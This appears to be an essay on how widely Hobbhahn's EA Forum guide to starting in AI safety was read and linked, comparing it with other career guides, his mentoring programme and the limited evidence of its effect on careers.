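Hobbhahn's guide has 131 karma and 13 comments on the EA Forum, several of them his own replies. Two other guides to technical work came out within ten weeks of it, so they had much the same audience. Hobbhahn's guide was about as popular as Peter Barnett's *How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022), which has 114 karma, and half as popular as Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), which has 270.

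Scores from other years are harder to compare. *AI safety resources and materials*, the forum's topic page for educational posts, lists two career guides from 2026 with only 7 and 20 karma. Those scores probably reflect how many people now vote on such posts more than the guides' quality. The page also lists Barnett's and Rogers-Smith's guides but not Hobbhahn's, so readers had to find his another way.

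One mirror of the forum shows 20 entries that link to Hobbhahn's post. Five are duplicates of posts that appeared on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, and three are Italian or Japanese translations, which leaves 12 distinct posts, including Hobbhahn's own. Among them are a monthly news round-up, a list of papers on aligning language models and a post about moving into AI safety from philosophy and programming. Two are older than the guide, so the link must have been added later. Nine of the 12 date from 2022 or earlier, and only one appeared after July 2023. The count misses links on other websites and in private messages, where people probably share a good deal of advice for newcomers.

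### Where newcomers would find it

Three of the places that recommend the guide matter most, because people go there looking for an introduction. Lizka (2022), in *Intro to AI risk*, arranged seven pieces into a trial reading sequence for the EA Forum and put Hobbhahn's last. Most of the others explain why AI could be dangerous or when very capable systems might arrive, and one sets out what AI governance could achieve. Only Hobbhahn's is mainly meant to help a reader who is already convinced get started. It takes about seven minutes to read, while the longest of the others takes 101.

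The EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings on effective altruism, also lists the guide in *More to explore on 'Risks from Artificial Intelligence'* (2022), under technical alignment work and directly above Rogers-Smith's. This page is further reading, which the Italian translation labels as optional, so many of the handbook's readers will never open it.

The third place is the 80,000 Hours career review of technical AI safety research, which in August 2026 still recommended Hobbhahn's guide to help readers "get oriented in the field". This is probably the best of the three places, since readers of a career review are already thinking about what to do next. But the recommendation is in the further reading, near the end of a very long page. Rogers-Smith's guide is one of the review's three top recommendations, and the review is largely based on it.

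80,000 Hours may also have kept the recommendation because nobody reconsidered it. It has added recent podcast episodes to the page, but the text still introduces OpenAI as well known for language models like GPT-4. Hobbhahn's guide has aged too, and its link to AGISF is broken. 80,000 Hours was also not completely independent of the guide, since Rohin Shah, who reviewed its article, and Alex Lawsen, its adviser, had both commented on Hobbhahn's draft.

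### Levin's advice to try technical research

The highest-karma post that links to the guide is Trevor Levin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022). "EAs" are people in the effective altruism movement. Levin argued that people can't tell whether they would be very good at something until they try it, and that careers differ enormously in how much good they do. He concluded that people should start with whichever career would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and rule it out only on good evidence. He thought this career was technical AI safety.

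Levin suggested that people early in their careers try it for a few months, and said they could stop if they were bored and miserable. He listed reading Hobbhahn's guide as the first step, followed by taking an AI course, doing the technical track of AGISF and writing summaries of existing research.

A commenter who worked in AI policy objected that policy had an even greater shortage of people than technical research. They guessed that only about 25 people were doing good applied AI policy work, and doubted that someone who could do either job should become the 200th technical researcher. They also thought a few months of studying alignment alone would do little for a policy career and might leave an odd gap on a CV. Levin, who was planning a career in governance, found much of this convincing and crossed out several of his claims.

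In May 2023 he withdrew the conclusion. He now thought that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or were a very strong fit for something else. He still stood by much of his reasoning, but governance now seemed more tractable to him and alignment research less so.

Hobbhahn's guide may still be a good way to try technical work, but its most prominent supporter on the forum no longer thinks most newcomers should begin there.

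### The longer guides

Barnett published his guide two weeks after Hobbhahn's. It describes how eleven people he had talked to got into AI safety research. William Saunders, for example, built up his machine-learning skills during a year and a half at Google before doing any safety work. Alex Turner changed both his research topic and his supervisor partway through a PhD. All eleven had studied a scientific or technical subject, and nearly all had at least started a PhD. Barnett warned that they were not a random sample and that he had talked only to people who had succeeded in getting into the field.

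These stories give a much better idea than Hobbhahn's encouragement of what people can have to give up to make the change. The reading advice is also more demanding. Many of Barnett's interviewees recommended at least one paper a day, while Hobbhahn tells beginners that skimming headlines is enough to build a habit. Both may be good advice for people at very different stages.

Rogers-Smith helps readers decide which job to aim for and whether they are on course to get it. He distinguishes research leads, who choose and direct projects, from contributors, who mostly carry them out, and treats experimental and theoretical work separately. As a rough test, he thinks applicants need to be first author of a workshop paper and about third author of a major conference paper to have a decent chance at one of the top 20 doctoral programmes in machine learning. He suggests that people considering a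 PhD ask whether they could find better mentorship in a job, and whether they would do well with a lot of freedom and little support.

He also tells readers to ask experienced people for an honest assessment, and to make it easy for them to say that a reader is not on track. He writes that great work in another area is probably better than mediocre technical work on alignment. Hobbhahn says little about how readers could tell that they should stop, though he gives them many reasons to start.

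Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) followed in September. He divides the preparation for an engineering job into seven levels, each with goals and a choice of resources:

1. the basic arguments about AI risk
2. software engineering
3. machine learning
4. deep learning
5. transformers, the design behind today's language models
6. reimplementing published papers
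7. original experiments

Mukobi estimates that each of the seven levels takes at least 100 to 200 hours, or 700 to 1,400 hours in all. Hobbhahn's year of part-time study is about enough for the first level. At two or three hours a week, all seven would take between four and a half and thirteen years.

Mukobi was not yet a research engineer himself, and he called his figures very rough. One commenter thought he expected too much at the sixth level, where readers were to reimplement a paper in 10 to 20 hours, and pointed to someone who had needed 220 hours. Even so, readers can use his goals to check which level they have reached and what to learn next, which they can't do with a short overview.

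In notes at the top of his post, Hobbhahn recommends two longer guides. He calls Rogers-Smith's "really really good" and says he enjoyed Mukobi's a lot. By August 2022, one commenter was wondering whether everyone was supposed to go to Rogers-Smith for up-to-date resources.

Mukobi's guide also seems to have stayed in use for longer. Not counting his own cross-post, 12 distinct posts link to it, the same number as for Hobbhahn's. But seven comments also link to it, four of them from 2025, including three in a thread where people asked career advisers questions. 80,000 Hours' *Technical AI safety upskilling resources* lists it among its overviews. Still, no guide has become the obvious place to send people, and in September 2026 a member of the EA Forum was still asking others where they point newcomers.

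### From a guide to a mentoring programme

In June 2022, a little over two months after the guide, Hobbhahn himself began a pilot of AI Safety Mentors and Mentees to give newcomers individual help. The Long-Term Future Fund provided a grant, and AI Safety Support provided organisational support. Five mentors took on between 10 and 15 mentees, and in November he invited applications from anyone.

He gave three reasons for the programme. Most courses ran only once a year and some were full-time, so they didn't suit everyone. Newcomers who didn't know where to look struggled to find material and people, and many were too intimidated to write to a researcher or post on a forum. He had written the guide to deal with the last two problems, so he evidently thought that some people needed more than a list of resources and some encouragement.

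By default, a mentor and mentee meet for 30 to 60 minutes every two weeks over three to five months. They agree on a schedule, usually starting with the parts of AGISF that suit the mentee's interests. The mentee then studies alone, brings questions to the meetings and finishes with a small project, such as a summary of a favourite paper. In the last call, they discuss what the mentee should do next. Hobbhahn wanted the administration to take each person less than ten minutes in total.

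The programme was for a narrower group than the guide. Applicants had to intend to work full-time in AI safety within about two years, and most of the first mentees were master's or doctoral students with a strong technical background. All five mentors agreed that mentoring made sense only for people who could consistently spend at least five hours a week on it, about twice the pace the guide had recommended. The pilot paid most mentees for their time, but Hobbhahn suspected that this led some to overestimate how many hours they could spare. He therefore made the programme unpaid by default and kept some funds for people who needed them.

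Hobbhahn evaluated the pilot by asking the three mentees who had finished or nearly finished. They estimated that it had raised their chance of getting deeper into AI safety by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points, and had saved them 0, 3 and 10 months. He had suggested that a gain of 10 points or three months would justify 5 to 15 hours of a mentor's time. All three mentees met the first threshold and two met the second. Three of the five mentors thought the work had been worth their time, and the other two thought it would be under slightly different conditions.

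These results are encouraging, but they come from three people guessing what they would have done without the programme. All three had been paid and were reporting to the people who ran it. Some other mentees had taken breaks or dropped out, and their answers might have been less favourable. Still, Hobbhahn asked the right question, and nobody seems to have asked readers of the guide what they would have done without it.

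### Did it change anyone's career?

In the comments, the reader who recognised all their own hesitations in Hobbhahn's post said they had bookmarked several resources, signed up for a newsletter and become clearer about what to do next, including asking for more help. Another reader also signed up for a newsletter, and a third expected to refer "lots of people" to the post. These comments are good evidence that some people found the guide useful. But none of these readers reported back on whether they had taken a course or found a job, and readers who gave up had little reason to comment.

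Surveys don't fill the gap. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* brings together several from around that time. In early 2021, AI Safety Support asked people what information they lacked, what would help them and why they were not working on AI safety. Academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas than people in industry were, so there was some demand for a guide like Hobbhahn's a year before he wrote it. In a separate survey of 61 AGISF participants, most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship after the course. Neither survey asked which guide, if any, had brought people into the field. The 2022 survey of alignment resources did ask what people would recommend to newcomers, but it left out career guides.

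Barnett's interviews show that reading can influence people's choice of career. Three of the eleven people he talked to said that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable AI, had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' writing. But they had all entered the field before Hobbhahn published his guide, so it could not have influenced that decision.

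The guide's effect on careers is therefore unmeasured. It would be hard to measure even with a better survey, because Hobbhahn mostly sends readers elsewhere. Someone who read his post, took AGISF and later found a job would probably credit the course. 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations how applicants could best build their skills. In its *Survey results*, BlueDot Impact's courses came up most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. If the guide led people to apply to programmes like these sooner, it may have done a lot of good for a seven-minute read. But most of its readers were already on the EA Forum, where they could easily have heard about the same programmes from someone else.
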